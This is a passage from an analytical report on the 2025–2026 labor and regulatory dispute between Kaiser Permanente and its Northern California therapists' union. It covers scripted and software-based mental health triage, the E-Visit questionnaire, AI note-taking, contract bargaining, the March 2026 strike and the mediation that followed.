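This problem comes from the choice of questions and would be easy to fix. In Kaiser Permanente's *Technology Aids Mental Health for the Blind*, Ken Shigematsu, a Kaiser mental health administrator, said some patients find it easier to answer questions about suicide on an iPad than face to face. Dana might have written on a form what she would not tell a therapist. But someone would need to be ready to respond, and the union found no sign that clinicians review E-Visit answers as they come in.

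Kaiser has described that review inconsistently. In a December 2025 article on E-Visits in general, it said a health care professional reviews the answers and the patient gets a reply within four hours. The union points out that its screenshots show recommendations within seconds. On another page, Kaiser says patients get self-care advice immediately and clinicians send any prescriptions later. The anxiety and depression E-Visit seems closer to the second description. The December article reports on a study of urinary infections, allergies, acne and travel advice, so the study's reassuring results on follow-up care don't apply to mental health.

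### The legal complaints and Kaiser's replies

All three complaints rely on California's triage law, including the limits in SB 221 on what unlicensed staff may do when they take a patient's call. The law defines triage as an assessment through communication with a physician, nurse or other qualified professional. In its April 2025 complaint, NUHW argued that if the clerks were not making the triage decisions, the software was, and that either would be illegal.

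Kaiser denies that clerks do triage. In a statement to Anderson (2025) for *Healthcare union alleges Kaiser Permanente illegally uses unlicensed clerks*, spokesperson Kathleen Campini Chambers called their role "strictly administrative". She said that clinicians make all clinical assessments, and that the screening questions direct patients to the most suitable type of appointment. The union's research director, Fred Seavey, said Kaiser told clerks to finish calls within two and a half minutes. Kaiser said it tracked average call times for staffing but set no limit.

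Kaiser reasonably argues that a clerk following a fixed script makes no clinical judgment, and that a licensed therapist assesses the patient at the intake. But Dana's intake could be two weeks after her call, and she gets that date because she answered no to a scripted question. The law specifically forbids unlicensed staff from using a patient's answers to decide when the patient must be seen. This is the union's strongest legal point, based on the evidence it has published. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told Romeo that state law requires a licensed professional to decide what level of care a patient needs.

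The union also argues that Kaiser violates parity law because members with physical symptoms can call an advice nurse. Kaiser replied that clinicians do not make appointments in any of its services. That comparison is fair if the call is mainly about scheduling, but less so if it is meant to determine how urgently the caller needs help.

Kaiser must use professional associations' criteria to choose a level of care. The union also says that Lucet's software uses proprietary measures instead, and that the E-Visit relies on two questionnaires intended to support a clinician's judgment.

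Only the July 2026 complaint cites California's limits on AI in coverage decisions. The limits apply when a health plan uses an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review whether care is medically necessary. The tool may not replace a provider's decision-making, or deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances.

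The union has to show that the E-Visit reviews requests for covered care, but not that it is AI, because the law covers any software tool. The union argues that the E-Visit does review such requests, because patients need a referral from Kaiser to get therapy, so offering them apps amounts to refusing care. Kaiser says the tool does not determine medical necessity. The June 8 result partly supports Kaiser, because it included the option of contacting the clinic. The AI provision therefore looks like a weaker basis for the complaint than the ordinary triage rules.

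KQED reported that Kaiser calls the E-Visit an additional route to care and says every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. The number may be an improvement, since the federal settlement of February 2026 covered some earlier E-Visit users who had received no contact details for booking. But northern patients who phone their clinic now reach the One Mental Health line, so the live person may well be a telephone service representative with a script.

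Becker's Behavioral Health's *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system* reports that Kaiser also said therapists and NUHW representatives had helped develop the E-Visit. If they did, the union shares some responsibility for the design, though not necessarily for Kaiser's decision to use it without a clinician's review.

The DMHC confirmed that it was investigating the July 2026 complaint but said the details were confidential. It told CalMatters that no union had previously filed a complaint about a health plan's use of algorithms and AI in mental health care, although the southern complaint of April 2025 was largely about an algorithm. The union said in July 2026 that the practices in its 2025 complaint about the northern phone system were still unaddressed. It also filed an unfair labor practice charge over that system.

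The union has also overstated the state's findings so far. In the E-Visit complaint, NUHW said the DMHC had already cited Kaiser in February 2025 for "this precise violation," meaning the lack of suicide screening. But the passage it quotes from the DMHC's report is about weak oversight of suicide screening in general, and the survey behind that report began in 2022, before the E-Visit existed. Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025) noted that the state had not explicitly cited Kaiser for using clerks or algorithms in triage.

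### The 70 cases and the Walnut Creek team

According to the northern complaint of July 2025, therapists had reported more than 70 cases since January in which the phone system had harmed patients or their care. The union gathered these reports from its own members. For example, the therapist who saw the patient after the suicide attempt had filled in an "objection to assignment" form, which union members use to report unsafe conditions to management.

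In some of the cases, the representatives did not identify high-risk patients. In others, patients with addictions waited up to ten business days for a general intake before anyone referred them to addiction medicine. Representatives also sent severely ill patients to outside providers, who then sent them back to Kaiser. Some callers described traumatic experiences at length because they thought they were talking to a therapist. The representatives introduce themselves as "Mental Health Representative," which probably adds to the confusion.

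These reports are good evidence that the system makes serious mistakes, and the account of the suicide attempt shows how one can happen, but they don't show how often such mistakes occur. The union says the system handles thousands of patients a week. If that means at least 2,000, it handled at least 56,000 over the 28 weeks to mid-July, and the 70 reported cases would be at most one in 800. The true rate of mistakes could be much higher, because therapists report only some of the mistakes they see, and many misdirected patients never reach a Kaiser therapist. The rate of dangerous mistakes could be lower, because the 70 cases include delays and upsetting conversations.

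Even an accurate count would not show that the new system is worse than the old one, because licensed clinicians also miss suicidal patients. A fair comparison would also count how many similar patients before January 2024 had routine bookings but turned out to need urgent care. Kaiser could probably get that number from its records, but neither side has published such a comparison.

The evidence on jobs is also limited. In NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback*, Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician at Kaiser's Walnut Creek center, said her team had shrunk from nine people to three. She told Romeo that on some days up to a third of her nearly two dozen triage calls were with patients who had struggled to get appropriate care. Capital & Main, which published Romeo's article, discloses that it receives financial support from NUHW. Kaiser told both outlets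 that its technology does not replace clinicians' expertise or judgment, but neither article gives Kaiser's staffing figures for Walnut Creek.

Khalsa's account of one site can't show how many triage jobs Kaiser has cut across the region, and she didn't say where the other six went. Some may have moved to the Regional Triage Center or to other work, as Ilana Marcucci-Morris did in Oakland when Kaiser reassigned her from triage in May 2025. Khalsa said telephone service representatives were now doing the team's work. In her account, then, a script had allowed lower-paid people to take over most of a licensed therapist's task.

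### Research on clinicians, scripts and questionnaires

The closest independent comparison comes from England, where callers to the National Health Service's 111 line first speak to a non-clinician using software. A clinician, usually a nurse, then calls many of them back to reassess them. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, compared the two assessments for 98,946 calls with what happened in the next 24 hours.

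The clinicians were more accurate. Of the patients they judged to need care within two hours, 46 percent went to an emergency department, compared with about 21 percent of those the non-clinicians judged to need it that soon. But the non-clinicians were more cautious. They had rated 93.5 percent of the patients who went to an emergency department as needing care within six hours, while the clinicians had rated 80.4 percent that way.

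This counts against the idea that scripted triage by unlicensed staff must miss more emergencies. The English system sends many people to urgent care who may not need it, while the union accuses Kaiser's system of leaving urgent patients waiting. A script can be written to err in either direction, and Kaiser's five-day question makes it easy to miss someone like Dana. Sexton and colleagues also found that, for patients later admitted to the hospital, the odds of a clinician underestimating their urgency were 66 percent higher in calls of five minutes or less than in calls of 10 to 15 minutes. This partly supports the union's objection to short calls. Individual clinicians also varied widely.

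The study included only calls that the non-clinicians had passed on to a clinician, and these concerned all kinds of urgent illness, mostly physical. The clinicians' advice may also have influenced who went to the hospital.

Self-assessment by app shows a similar pattern. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* tested an app with 2,274 adults who walked into an emergency department. The app's urgency rating exactly matched professional triage in 42.6 percent of cases, was higher in 51.1 percent and was lower in 6.3 percent. That app was also not specific to mental health.

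*Improving the time-efficiency of initial mental health assessment (triaging)* (Fernando, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in Australia in which some patients answered questions online, including questions about suicide risk, before a clinician phoned them. Their calls were about three minutes shorter than the usual 25 minutes. The researchers excluded patients at increased risk of suicide, and every patient still spoke to a clinician, so the trial does not support removing clinicians from initial assessments.

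Standard questions may also reduce bias. Rush's *Can Digital Tools Fix Bias in Mental Health Triage?* describes a study of more than 74,000 children's visits to emergency departments. Staff were more likely to underestimate the needs of Black and Hispanic children and of those who preferred Spanish to English. Rush argues for combining standard questions with clinicians' judgment, since software trained on past decisions can reproduce the same bias.

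### Which tools are AI

In this dispute, "AI" can mean either a program with fixed rules or one built by machine learning. A program with fixed rules follows what its designers wrote, so anyone with the rules can work out the result by hand. For example, it might add up a patient's answers and recommend an app for any score below 5. In machine learning, developers give a program many examples, such as past patients' answers and what later happened to them, and the program derives its own way of weighing new answers. The results may be more accurate, but even the developers may find them hard to explain.

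| Tool | What is publicly known | Evidence of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Northern phone scripts | Representatives follow branching questions | None |
| Southern screening program | Software scores answers and suggests a type of care | None; Kaiser says it uses no AI |
| E-Visit | Recommendations appear at once and vary with the scores | None; Kaiser has not described the technology |
| Session-recording software | Produces summaries and draft notes from recorded speech | Yes |
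| Limbic | AI assistants for intake and patient support | Yes, but not in use at Kaiser in April 2026 |

Kaiser's denial is firmer for the southern program than for the E-Visit. It told Anderson that the southern tool uses neither AI nor large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Lucet said only that it does not use generative AI or large language models for clinical decisions, which does not rule out other kinds of machine learning. Kaiser said of the E-Visit that it "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity." The E-Visit could still use AI for other purposes, and Kaiser gave CalMatters no further details.

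The union has described the technology more loosely over time. Its southern complaint of April 2025 refers to an algorithm and makes no claim about AI. When the union announced the northern complaint that July, it said representatives "use an algorithm," though the scripts it had obtained show only branching questions. By the summer of 2026, some therapists were describing Kaiser's triage as AI. The union's president, Sophia Mendoza, was more careful, telling Becker's Behavioral Health that Kaiser had refused to disclose the E-Visit's technology but that the E-Visit replaced therapists' judgment "whether or not it technically employs AI."

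Mendoza is right that the label makes little difference to a patient like Dana, but it matters more to the future of therapists' jobs. Scoring a questionnaire is not new, and a program that does only this cannot hold a conversation. Kaiser told NPR it was evaluating tools from Limbic, a British company, to help members get care. Limbic sells assistants that converse with patients, including a chatbot that offers cognitive behavioral therapy exercises at any hour.

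Rogers Behavioral Health, a provider based in Wisconsin, already uses Limbic for intake. Rogers workers told Romeo that more patients had been placed in the wrong level of care since Limbic was introduced, including one at severe risk of suicide. Rogers said that only licensed clinicians make placement decisions. These are again staff accounts without a comparison group. NUHW also has an interest at Rogers, because workers at the Rogers facility in West Allis, Wisconsin, voted to join the union in April 2026.

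### Software that records therapy sessions

The clearest use of AI in Kaiser's mental health care is note-taking. KQED's *Is AI Coming for Your Therapist's Job?*, a podcast episode from early 2026, explains how note-taking software works in medical visits. The clinician asks the patient's permission and records the conversation on a phone. The software summarizes the conversation and writes notes for the patient's chart, and the clinician needs to check those notes for mistakes. Kaiser's therapists could choose whether to use it.

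Some experts outside Kaiser support note-taking software. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that help with documentation was a clear benefit of AI, and that nearly 40 products offered it. She had not yet seen AI replace any jobs in mental health care. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at UC Berkeley, told KQED that recording tools could reduce clinicians' workload without invading privacy too much.

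Therapists object that they do not know where Kaiser keeps the recordings, for how long, or who can see them. They also told CalMatters that the company will not disclose how it uses or shares the data. Without that information, patients cannot give informed consent to being recorded. Kaiser told KQED in a statement that AI does not make medical decisions or replace human assessment, and that it could improve diagnosis and save clinicians' time. The parts KQED quoted do not address storage or access.

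Therapists also worry that patients will hold back if they know the software is recording. A session may include family conflicts or trauma that a patient has never discussed with anyone else. Marcucci-Morris said she would not want her own sessions recorded. Patients can decline, but some may find it awkward to refuse a therapist they depend on. Therapists fear that Kaiser will eventually require them to use the software, even when they think it could harm a patient.

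The software could also renew the dispute over how therapists spend their time. KQED reported that Kaiser wants it to free clinicians to see more patients in a day. The need to write notes was one of the main reasons therapists fought for indirect patient care time in both long strikes. If software writes the notes, Kaiser could argue that therapists need less of that time, but therapists could instead use the hours saved to prepare for sessions and call patients in crisis.

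## The contract talks and the one-day strike of 18 March 2026

About 2,400 Kaiser therapists in Northern California and the Central Valley struck for 24 hours on March 18, 2026, eight months into talks to replace their 2022 contract. The union said publicly that Kaiser was preparing to replace therapists with AI. But Kaiser's main proposals concerned older issues: how many new patients therapists must take, how much time they get between appointments, and how freely Kaiser may send patients to outside providers.

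### Eight months of talks

The talks began on July 8, 2025, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Final session of 2025 concludes with one tentative agreement* (2025). Most of the public information about them comes from Kaiser's bulletins to its therapists, which describe Kaiser's offers in some detail but often give only the topics of the union's proposals.

Kaiser made its pay offer on August 12 and presented its main demands two weeks later. The contract expired on September 30, and the therapists kept working. When the two sides compared lists on November 10, they still had 19 open items (Kaiser Permanente, 2025). Over the winter they settled some smaller matters, such as phone and internet costs and the sharing of workplace safety plans. The 29th session, on March 12, produced no new proposals.

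Kaiser first offered raises of 17 percent over four years and increased the offer to 17.5 percent in January, according to Kaiser Permanente's *First session in 2026 aimed at forward momentum and progress* (2026). Kaiser said the original offer would already keep the therapists among the highest paid in Northern California. The raises in the 2025 southern contract total 20 percent. The union made several counterproposals on wages, but neither side's announcements give the size of the raises it sought. KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike* reported that the union said the dispute was not about pay.

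The table shows where the two sides stood on the main issues before the strike.

| Issue | 2022 contract | Kaiser's proposal | Union's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises | 4%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 17.5% over four years | Counterproposals, figure not published |
| New and returning patients | One new to five returning | No fixed ratio | Keep a ratio; some movement in September |
| Indirect patient care time | 20% of eligible hours | A narrower definition | Keep the existing time |
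| Outside providers | Some limits on changing the model of care | Free use of the outside network | No further outsourcing |
| Layoffs | Terms in Article 11 | Three months' pay and benefits, four after 20 years' service | Its own severance proposal |
| New technology | No article | A letter stating that technology is intended to support clinicians | The "assist, not replace" clause |

### The terms Kaiser wanted to change

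Kaiser wanted to end the ratio of new to returning patients. Kaiser Permanente (2025) argued that it no longer needed the ratio because its larger outside network let it schedule return visits at rates above the legal requirement. It also said the ratio could delay appointments, for example when the contract reserves a therapist's opening for a returning patient.

Suppose a therapist has 30 appointments a week. Under the ratio, five go to new patients and 25 to returning ones. If the therapist keeps every new patient, each can average five return visits in the long run. If Kaiser doubled the number of new patients to ten, only 20 appointments would remain for return visits, or two per patient. Patients who needed more would have to wait longer or see someone else.

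Kaiser could send many of these patients to its outside network. Kaiser said in *Key proposals reintroduced at NUHW bargaining* (2025) that about half of its patients already saw an outside provider. Removing the ratio could therefore make Kaiser's own therapists more like an intake service. But Kaiser could also use the freedom to give some therapists fewer new patients. The federal settlement of February 2026 also limited Kaiser's choices by requiring a process for stopping intakes that would crowd out existing patients.

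The ratio dates from 2015, and the 2022 contract strengthened it by counting patients as new after a shorter gap in treatment. The 20 percent allowance for indirect patient care was the main gain of the ten-week strike. In August 2025 Kaiser proposed to bring the allowance closer to the southern allocation.

Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining continues with key proposals on the table* (2026), a message sent two weeks after the strike, describes the proposal in more detail. Kaiser would keep the 20 percent figure but no longer apply it to hours spent in training and department meetings. Kaiser called this "closing a loophole" and acknowledged that most therapists would lose a little time. The 2022 contract already excludes meetings and similar duties from the calculation, so it is unclear how many more hours Kaiser wanted to remove.

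A therapist with 38 eligible hours gets 7.6 hours of indirect care time. If the new definition excluded two of those 38 hours, the allowance would fall to 7.2 hours, a loss of 24 minutes a week. The reduction is small, as Kaiser said, but it is about half of what therapists won in the 2022 strike beyond Kaiser's last offer before the walkout.

Emma Olsen, a Kaiser psychologist in Vallejo, greatly overstated the proposal when she told the Associated Press that management was "trying to take all that time away." But the therapists had reason to defend even small amounts of that time. Natalie Rogers, who works in the emergency room at Kaiser San Rafael, said in Claycord's *Kaiser Mental Health Care Workers Stage 1 Day Strike* (2026) that therapists used to do their paperwork unpaid in the evenings and at night.

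### Outside providers, layoffs and technology

Kaiser's third main demand was the right to determine its "model of care," which covers how it assesses patients, who treats them and where. Kaiser Permanente (2026) told the therapists that it wanted to use its outside network "without constraint." The union expected this to lead to layoffs and pointed out that the proposal included severance packages.

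According to Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining continues during 16th session* (2025), laid-off therapists would get three months' pay and benefits, or four months' after 20 years of service. But severance terms are poor evidence of planned layoffs, because workers benefit from having such terms. Kaiser Permanente's *Bargaining continues in 25th session since July 2025* (2026) reported that the union revised its own severance proposal in January.

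Kaiser replied that the union was citing layoff language that had been in its contracts for decades. But Kaiser Permanente's *Negotiations focus on patient access, therapist support* (2025) referred to "updated language around reductions in force," so Kaiser had proposed changes to the old terms. Kaiser had also put severance in the same proposal as its freedom to use outside providers, which made it reasonable for the union to suspect a link.

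On technology, Kaiser offered in September to communicate and discuss any changes that materially affected therapists or their practice, according to Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining sessions provide robust exchanges* (2025). Kaiser Permanente (2025) told its staff that by November it was also offering a letter saying that new technology was intended to support clinicians. The union held out for the southern "assist, not replace" clause. Both the letter and the clause describe an intention, and the main difference is that only the clause says technology is not meant to replace clinicians.

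Ilana Marcucci-Morris, an Oakland social worker on the union's bargaining committee, told KQED that Kaiser's negotiators denied any intention to replace therapists. She said that when the committee asked them to put that in the contract, they answered that they could not predict the future and needed flexibility.

Kaiser told GovTech that its proposal would commit it to bargaining over changes to work. Depending on the wording, that could help the therapists more than a statement of intention, because Kaiser would have to negotiate with the union before a change took effect. But the union was already accusing Kaiser of changing triage without bargaining, so it had little reason to be reassured.

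Kaiser was asking the northern therapists for much of what it had in the south: no fixed ratio, less protected time, and freedom to use outside providers in return for severance terms. It did not want to repeat the southern contract's clause on technology. The union wanted that clause in the north without the concessions its southern members had made.

### The unfair labor practice charge

The union based the strike on a charge that Kaiser had introduced its new triage system in Northern California without bargaining. Federal law generally requires employers to bargain with a union before they change its members' working conditions. NUHW said in July 2025 that it had been trying to raise its concerns since Kaiser introduced the system in 2024, and that Kaiser had refused to discuss them.

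The union had also complained about triage to the DMHC, which enforces the rules on what unlicensed staff may do with patients' answers. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) decides whether an employer had to negotiate before making a change. Kaiser could therefore have broken labor law by introducing its system without negotiating, even if the system complied with health care law, and the reverse is also possible.

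Because their contract had expired, the therapists could have struck over workloads or pay even without the charge. But a valid charge would protect them from permanent replacement.

This protection matters less in a one-day strike than in an open-ended one, since an employer has little time or reason to recruit permanent replacements for a single day. The charge also helped with publicity, because it made triage the formal reason for the strike, and therapists could already point to triage work they had lost.

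Neither Kaiser nor the union reported an NLRB ruling on the charge in their statements around the strike, so "unfair labor practice strike" was still the union's own description. Marcucci-Morris told NPR that "part of" the strike was about the erosion of licensed triage.

### The vote and the walkout

The therapists began voting in late January, just as a much larger strike started at Kaiser. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 31,000 nurses and other health professionals in California and Hawaii walked out on January 26 and were due back on February 24. They belonged to a different union, the United Nurses Associations of California/Union of Health Care Professionals (UNAC/UHCP), which negotiated separately. Its settlement with Kaiser did not cover the therapists, whose dispute continued.

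NUHW closed its vote on February 21 and announced that 92 percent had authorized a one-day strike. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Mental Health Therapists Vote To Strike Just As Nurses Are Returning*, summarizing a San Francisco Chronicle report, specifies that this was 92 percent of members who voted. The union's announcement did not give the turnout.

The walkout ran from 6 a.m. on March 18 to 6 a.m. on March 19, with picket lines in Oakland, Sacramento, Santa Rosa, Santa Clara and Fresno. In Oakland, hundreds of therapists, nurses and supporters marched to Kaiser's headquarters, according to *Kaiser mental health therapists strike to uphold patient care* (People's World, 2026).

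The California Nurses Association called more than 23,000 Kaiser nurses out on a sympathy strike. National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold 24-hour sympathy strike March 18* named AI as a concern the nurses shared with the therapists. The engineers of Local 39 also joined. Both unions had supported the therapists in 2018, when AI was not an issue, so their support did not depend on it.

Kaiser had active contracts with both unions, according to *Kaiser Permanente One-Day Strike Expected to Affect Northern California Locations*, a notice from LACERA, the pension fund for Los Angeles County employees. Their members' right to join the strike therefore depended partly on what those contracts said about sympathy strikes. The union called out 23,000 nurses, some of whom may have gone to work.

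Kaiser kept its facilities open and warned that it might have to postpone some appointments, but it did not announce how many it postponed. In 2022 the union put the therapists' normal workload at about 50,000 appointments a week, or 10,000 each weekday. If that was still roughly right, cancelling a full day of therapy appointments would have affected about a tenth as many as Kaiser cancelled during the ten-week strike. The nurses' absence may also have disrupted other kinds of care.

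Some critics on the left thought a single day was too little. *25,000 Kaiser healthcare workers carry out one-day strike* (2026), published by WSWS, a socialist website hostile to union leaderships, argued that NUHW should have called its members out alongside the 31,000 UNAC/UHCP strikers. A joint strike would have put more pressure on Kaiser. But the northern therapists had lost almost ten weeks' pay in 2022, and the union had asked them to vote for only one day.

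### How AI moved up the list of grievances

When the strike vote opened in January, NUHW's *Another Kaiser Strike?* (2026) already mentioned AI in its subheading. But its list of Kaiser's bargaining demands put the threat to the therapists' earlier gains first, layoffs and outsourcing second, and AI third. NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente Mental Health Therapists in Northern California and Central Valley* (2026), which announced the result of the vote in February, used the same order.

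The National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) changed the order of its demands on March 4, when it announced the date of the strike. The announcement led with AI and new technology and discussed Kaiser's refusal of the clause at length. A short list of other demands followed, including layoffs and, last, the 2022 gains. The union repeated this order on the eve of the strike. In July, NUHW's *Kaiser’s “Terrible Three” Contract Proposals* (2026) also put AI first.

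Kaiser's bulletins show no change in its position that would explain the new order. Kaiser had been offering the same kind of wording on technology since the fall. The union probably also saw that a strike over AI would interest people who had never heard of indirect patient care time.

Headlines about the strike matched the union's new emphasis on AI. AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* opened with the fear of replacement and only later discussed time for notes and messages. KFF Health News summarized the Chronicle's coverage under a similar headline, *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI*. In February, before the union changed its emphasis, KQED had described the vote as being about "proposed changes to care protocols."

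Local coverage was generally broader. Claycord wrote that the strike was about AI "among other things" and explained the union's defense of indirect care time. KTVU focused on who screens patients. KQED (2026) named both AI and patient care in its headline and also covered layoffs, workloads and outside contractors. People's World, which is sympathetic to the union, presented the strike first as a defense of the 2022 gains. On national radio, NPR host Mary Louise Kelly called AI "one of the reasons" for the strike when she introduced Chatterjee's *A strike by therapists spotlights a growing concern* (2026).

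The therapists did not all rank the issues the same way. One striker told WSWS that the threat of replacement was one of her main reasons for striking, but she also said Kaiser wanted to roll back everything the last strike had won. That was an exaggeration, since Kaiser was not proposing, for example, to undo the 2022 raises.

### Whether Kaiser planned to replace therapists

Two days before the strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told its therapists in a message that the idea of replacing them with AI was "categorically untrue." It said that it had increased the number of licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25 percent in five years and had never had a reduction in force of mental health clinicians there. It also said that it had doubled its mental health workforce in ten years, though in a statement to KQED it said "nearly doubled."

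The union's own numbers support the claim of growth. It put the northern unit at about 2,000 therapists in 2022 and 2,400 in 2026, a 20 percent increase. Kaiser also reported that its number of licensed clinicians in the north rose from 2,887 to 2,990 in the year to March 31, 2025, with more than 100 positions still open. Kaiser's totals are larger than the union's, so they probably include clinicians outside the unit. They are also headcounts, so they do not show how many hours the clinicians worked.

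That year is a useful test because it began shortly after Kaiser introduced its new phone line. Kaiser added 103 clinicians while telephone service representatives were taking over much of the first screening, so the change did not reduce overall employment, whatever its effect on triage jobs.

But past hiring is weak evidence of what Kaiser will do when the technology improves. AP reported that Kaiser was not using AI for therapy and that the union feared the technology would become good enough to be attractive. Kaiser needed people to treat a growing number of patients from 2021 to 2026, so it would have hired therapists in those years whether or not it hoped to need fewer later.

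The record on layoffs has a similar weakness, because an employer can reduce the staff in a role by reassigning people or leaving vacancies unfilled. The triage team in Walnut Creek shrank from nine to three, and Kaiser moved Marcucci-Morris out of triage in Oakland, yet Kaiser could truthfully say that it had laid off no therapists. It does lay off other staff. Los Angeles Daily News' *KP laying off 216 workers, deepening tensions amid nurses' labor talks* (2025) reported 216 layoffs across California in the fall of 2025, including 184 in the Bay Area.

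The union's main evidence was that Kaiser refused to accept the clause and, when the bargaining committee asked about layoffs, answered that it wanted "flexibility." The refusal is striking because Kaiser had signed the same language in Southern California only two months before the northern talks began. It also seems inconsistent with Kaiser's message to staff, headed "AI (artificial intelligence) cannot replace mental health clinicians." If Kaiser was sure of that, it would have given up very little by promising that it did not intend to replace them.

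Still, a company with no plan to replace anyone could have good reasons to refuse the clause. Kaiser said that laws, technology and patients' expectations change, and that restrictive wording could prevent it from adapting. A therapist reassigned after a software change might file a grievance under the clause, and Kaiser would have to defend itself even if it won. Kaiser may also have been withholding the clause to trade it for a concession. In the south, it had agreed to the wording in a settlement that let it use outside providers freely, a term the northern union was still resisting.

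The word "flexibility" is even weaker evidence. Kaiser also used it in its bulletins to argue for abolishing the patient ratio, redefining indirect care time and expanding the outside network. Its negotiators may have used the word in bargaining to avoid a direct answer about AI, or they may have used it on every issue.

The refusal shows that Kaiser wanted to keep its options open, and some outside experts thought those options would grow. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told NPR that clinical use of AI was still limited, partly because the tools were poorly tested and expensive to run. Small practices lack the staff and infrastructure for them, but Kaiser is one of the organizations most likely to have both. Torous expected a mixed model in which therapists treat patients and AI helps with exercises between sessions. Therapists would still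 have work under that model, but it is unclear how many Kaiser would need.

Adam Horwitz, a psychiatry researcher at the University of Michigan, told KQED that health care companies often use high-level meetings to decide how to introduce AI, without much input from workers, and that this breeds mistrust. If the union's charge is correct, Kaiser's handling of triage fits that description. Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician in Walnut Creek, told NPR that if Kaiser used AI, clinicians should still help decide what level of care patients need.

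The therapists had stronger evidence that outside providers could replace them. Kaiser was already sending about half of its patients to such providers, was asking for the right to send more, and had included severance terms in the same proposal. Olsen told People's World that Kaiser would always find a new way to avoid "just hiring more therapists." Kaiser had hired more therapists, but its proposals would also have made it easier to do without them.

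## Mediation after the strike and the AI terms of other Kaiser unions

The one-day strike in March 2026 did not end the deadlock in Northern California. Kaiser and the therapists' union met for the 34th time on June 4 and agreed to bring in a mediator, but the union said four days of mediation in August made no progress. Kaiser's main new offer in those months was a joint committee on AI, similar to what it had agreed to with other unions. Those unions also have an agreement that limits layoffs, but Kaiser's published offers to the therapists do not include a similar one.

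### Kaiser's proposal for an AI committee

In a June 11 message to its therapists, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said the committee of managers, mental health clinicians and union representatives would "provide input and recommendations" on how Kaiser introduces and uses AI in mental health care. The message does not include the proposal's wording or specify the committee's size or when Kaiser would have to consult it.

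The Southern California contract has both a joint committee and the "assist, not replace" clause. Kaiser was now offering Northern California a committee without the clause. In the fall of 2025 it had offered a letter saying that technology was intended to support clinicians, but its messages from June to August 2026 do not mention one. A committee would let therapists object to a new tool, and the clause would let them hold Kaiser to a stated purpose, but neither would let them block the tool.

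Kaiser argued that AI could help with certain tasks and make care easier to navigate, and that the committee would give clinicians a say. It complained that the union had rejected the committee "without engaging on its substance." The union publicly opposed Kaiser's position on AI as a whole, which NUHW's *Tuesday SF supervisors to hold Kaiser mental health hearing* (2026) called a "blank check." That description is fair, since the committee could only make recommendations, though Kaiser would keep almost as much control under the clause the union wanted.

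The union still had reasons to reject the committee. Kaiser said the committee addressed the union's concerns about AI, so accepting it could have weakened the demand for the clause. Kaiser was also asking for "sole discretion" to "determine or modify" its operating and clinical models of care, which include how it assesses patients, according to NUHW (2026). With that wording in the contract, Kaiser could argue that the union had already agreed to changes in triage, whatever the committee recommended. The southern therapists accepted similar wording in 2025.

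### The hearing, the mediation and the resolution

Kaiser wanted mediation to start at once. In a July 1 message, *An update on contract negotiations* (2026), it accused the union's leaders of stalling because they were not available until August.

Kaiser also used pay to press for a deal. The 17.5 percent raise on offer consisted of 5 percent on ratification, 4.5 percent in October 2026 and 4 percent in each of the next two years, which compounds to about 18.7 percent. None of it was retroactive. Kaiser estimated in August that a full-time therapist with a master's degree and seven years' experience had already missed up to $5,900 because its earlier offers had not taken effect. Holding out did lose therapists money, but this was because Kaiser refused back pay, and every month without a contract also saved Kaiser money.

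The union sought political support in July. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Motion No. M26-56* (2026) scheduled a hearing for July 21 on how Kaiser's proposals could affect its clinicians, professional standards, and the city employees and residents enrolled with Kaiser. According to KQED, the city, its school district and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums in 2025 to cover more than 39,000 employees and retirees. The day before the hearing, the union filed its complaint about the E-Visit, Kaiser's online questionnaire.

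Kaiser declined to attend but sent the supervisors a letter. Becker's Behavioral Health's *San Francisco urges Kaiser to drop behavioral health demands* (2026) quotes Kaiser's assurance that AI does not "replace licensed clinicians or provide therapy instead of therapists." That assurance describes Kaiser's current practice, but the dispute is largely about what Kaiser may do over the next four years.

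The supervisors were unhappy that Kaiser did not attend. Rafael Mandelman, the board's president, said its absence suggested that the workers had accurately described a business "interested in squeezing efficiencies out of an under-resourced part of its operation," according to NUHW's *San Francisco supervisors show support for Kaiser therapists at special hearing* (2026). The absence is not evidence of that, since a company may avoid a hostile hearing during contract talks whether or not the accusations are true. But Kaiser did lose the chance to answer the therapists' testimony.

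Leaders of the National Association of Social Workers and the Psychotherapy Action Network also spoke against Kaiser's stance, according to the National Union of Healthcare Workers. The union quoted testimony that AI can help with administrative tasks but should not replace a clinician's judgment, especially when patients are in crisis. Kaiser says much the same about its own use of AI. The union and Kaiser disagree about whether to put this principle in the contract and whether Kaiser's triage already violates it.

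Mediation took place from August 11 to 14. Just before it began, Kaiser Permanente told the therapists in *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) that it was optimistic and was still offering the AI committee. On September 1 the union announced that the four days had brought no progress and that the two sides had set no further dates. By then the therapists had authorized a three-day strike, but the union had not scheduled it.

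The same afternoon, the 11 supervisors unanimously adopted a resolution calling on Kaiser to withdraw three demands, which concerned AI, layoffs and outsourcing, and control of the model of care. The supervisors have no power over the contract, but they have some influence because the city is a Kaiser customer. The union's announcement mentions no threat to take the city's business elsewhere.

Press accounts made the AI demand sound more definite than it was. The terms of Kaiser's proposed contract made public so far omit a statement that AI is not meant to replace therapists, but they do not give Kaiser the right to replace them. Local News Matters reported that the contract did give Kaiser that ability. Becker's Behavioral Health wrote that Kaiser itself said it was using AI to screen patients, but the sentence closely follows the union's press release, which said "algorithms" rather than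 "AI."

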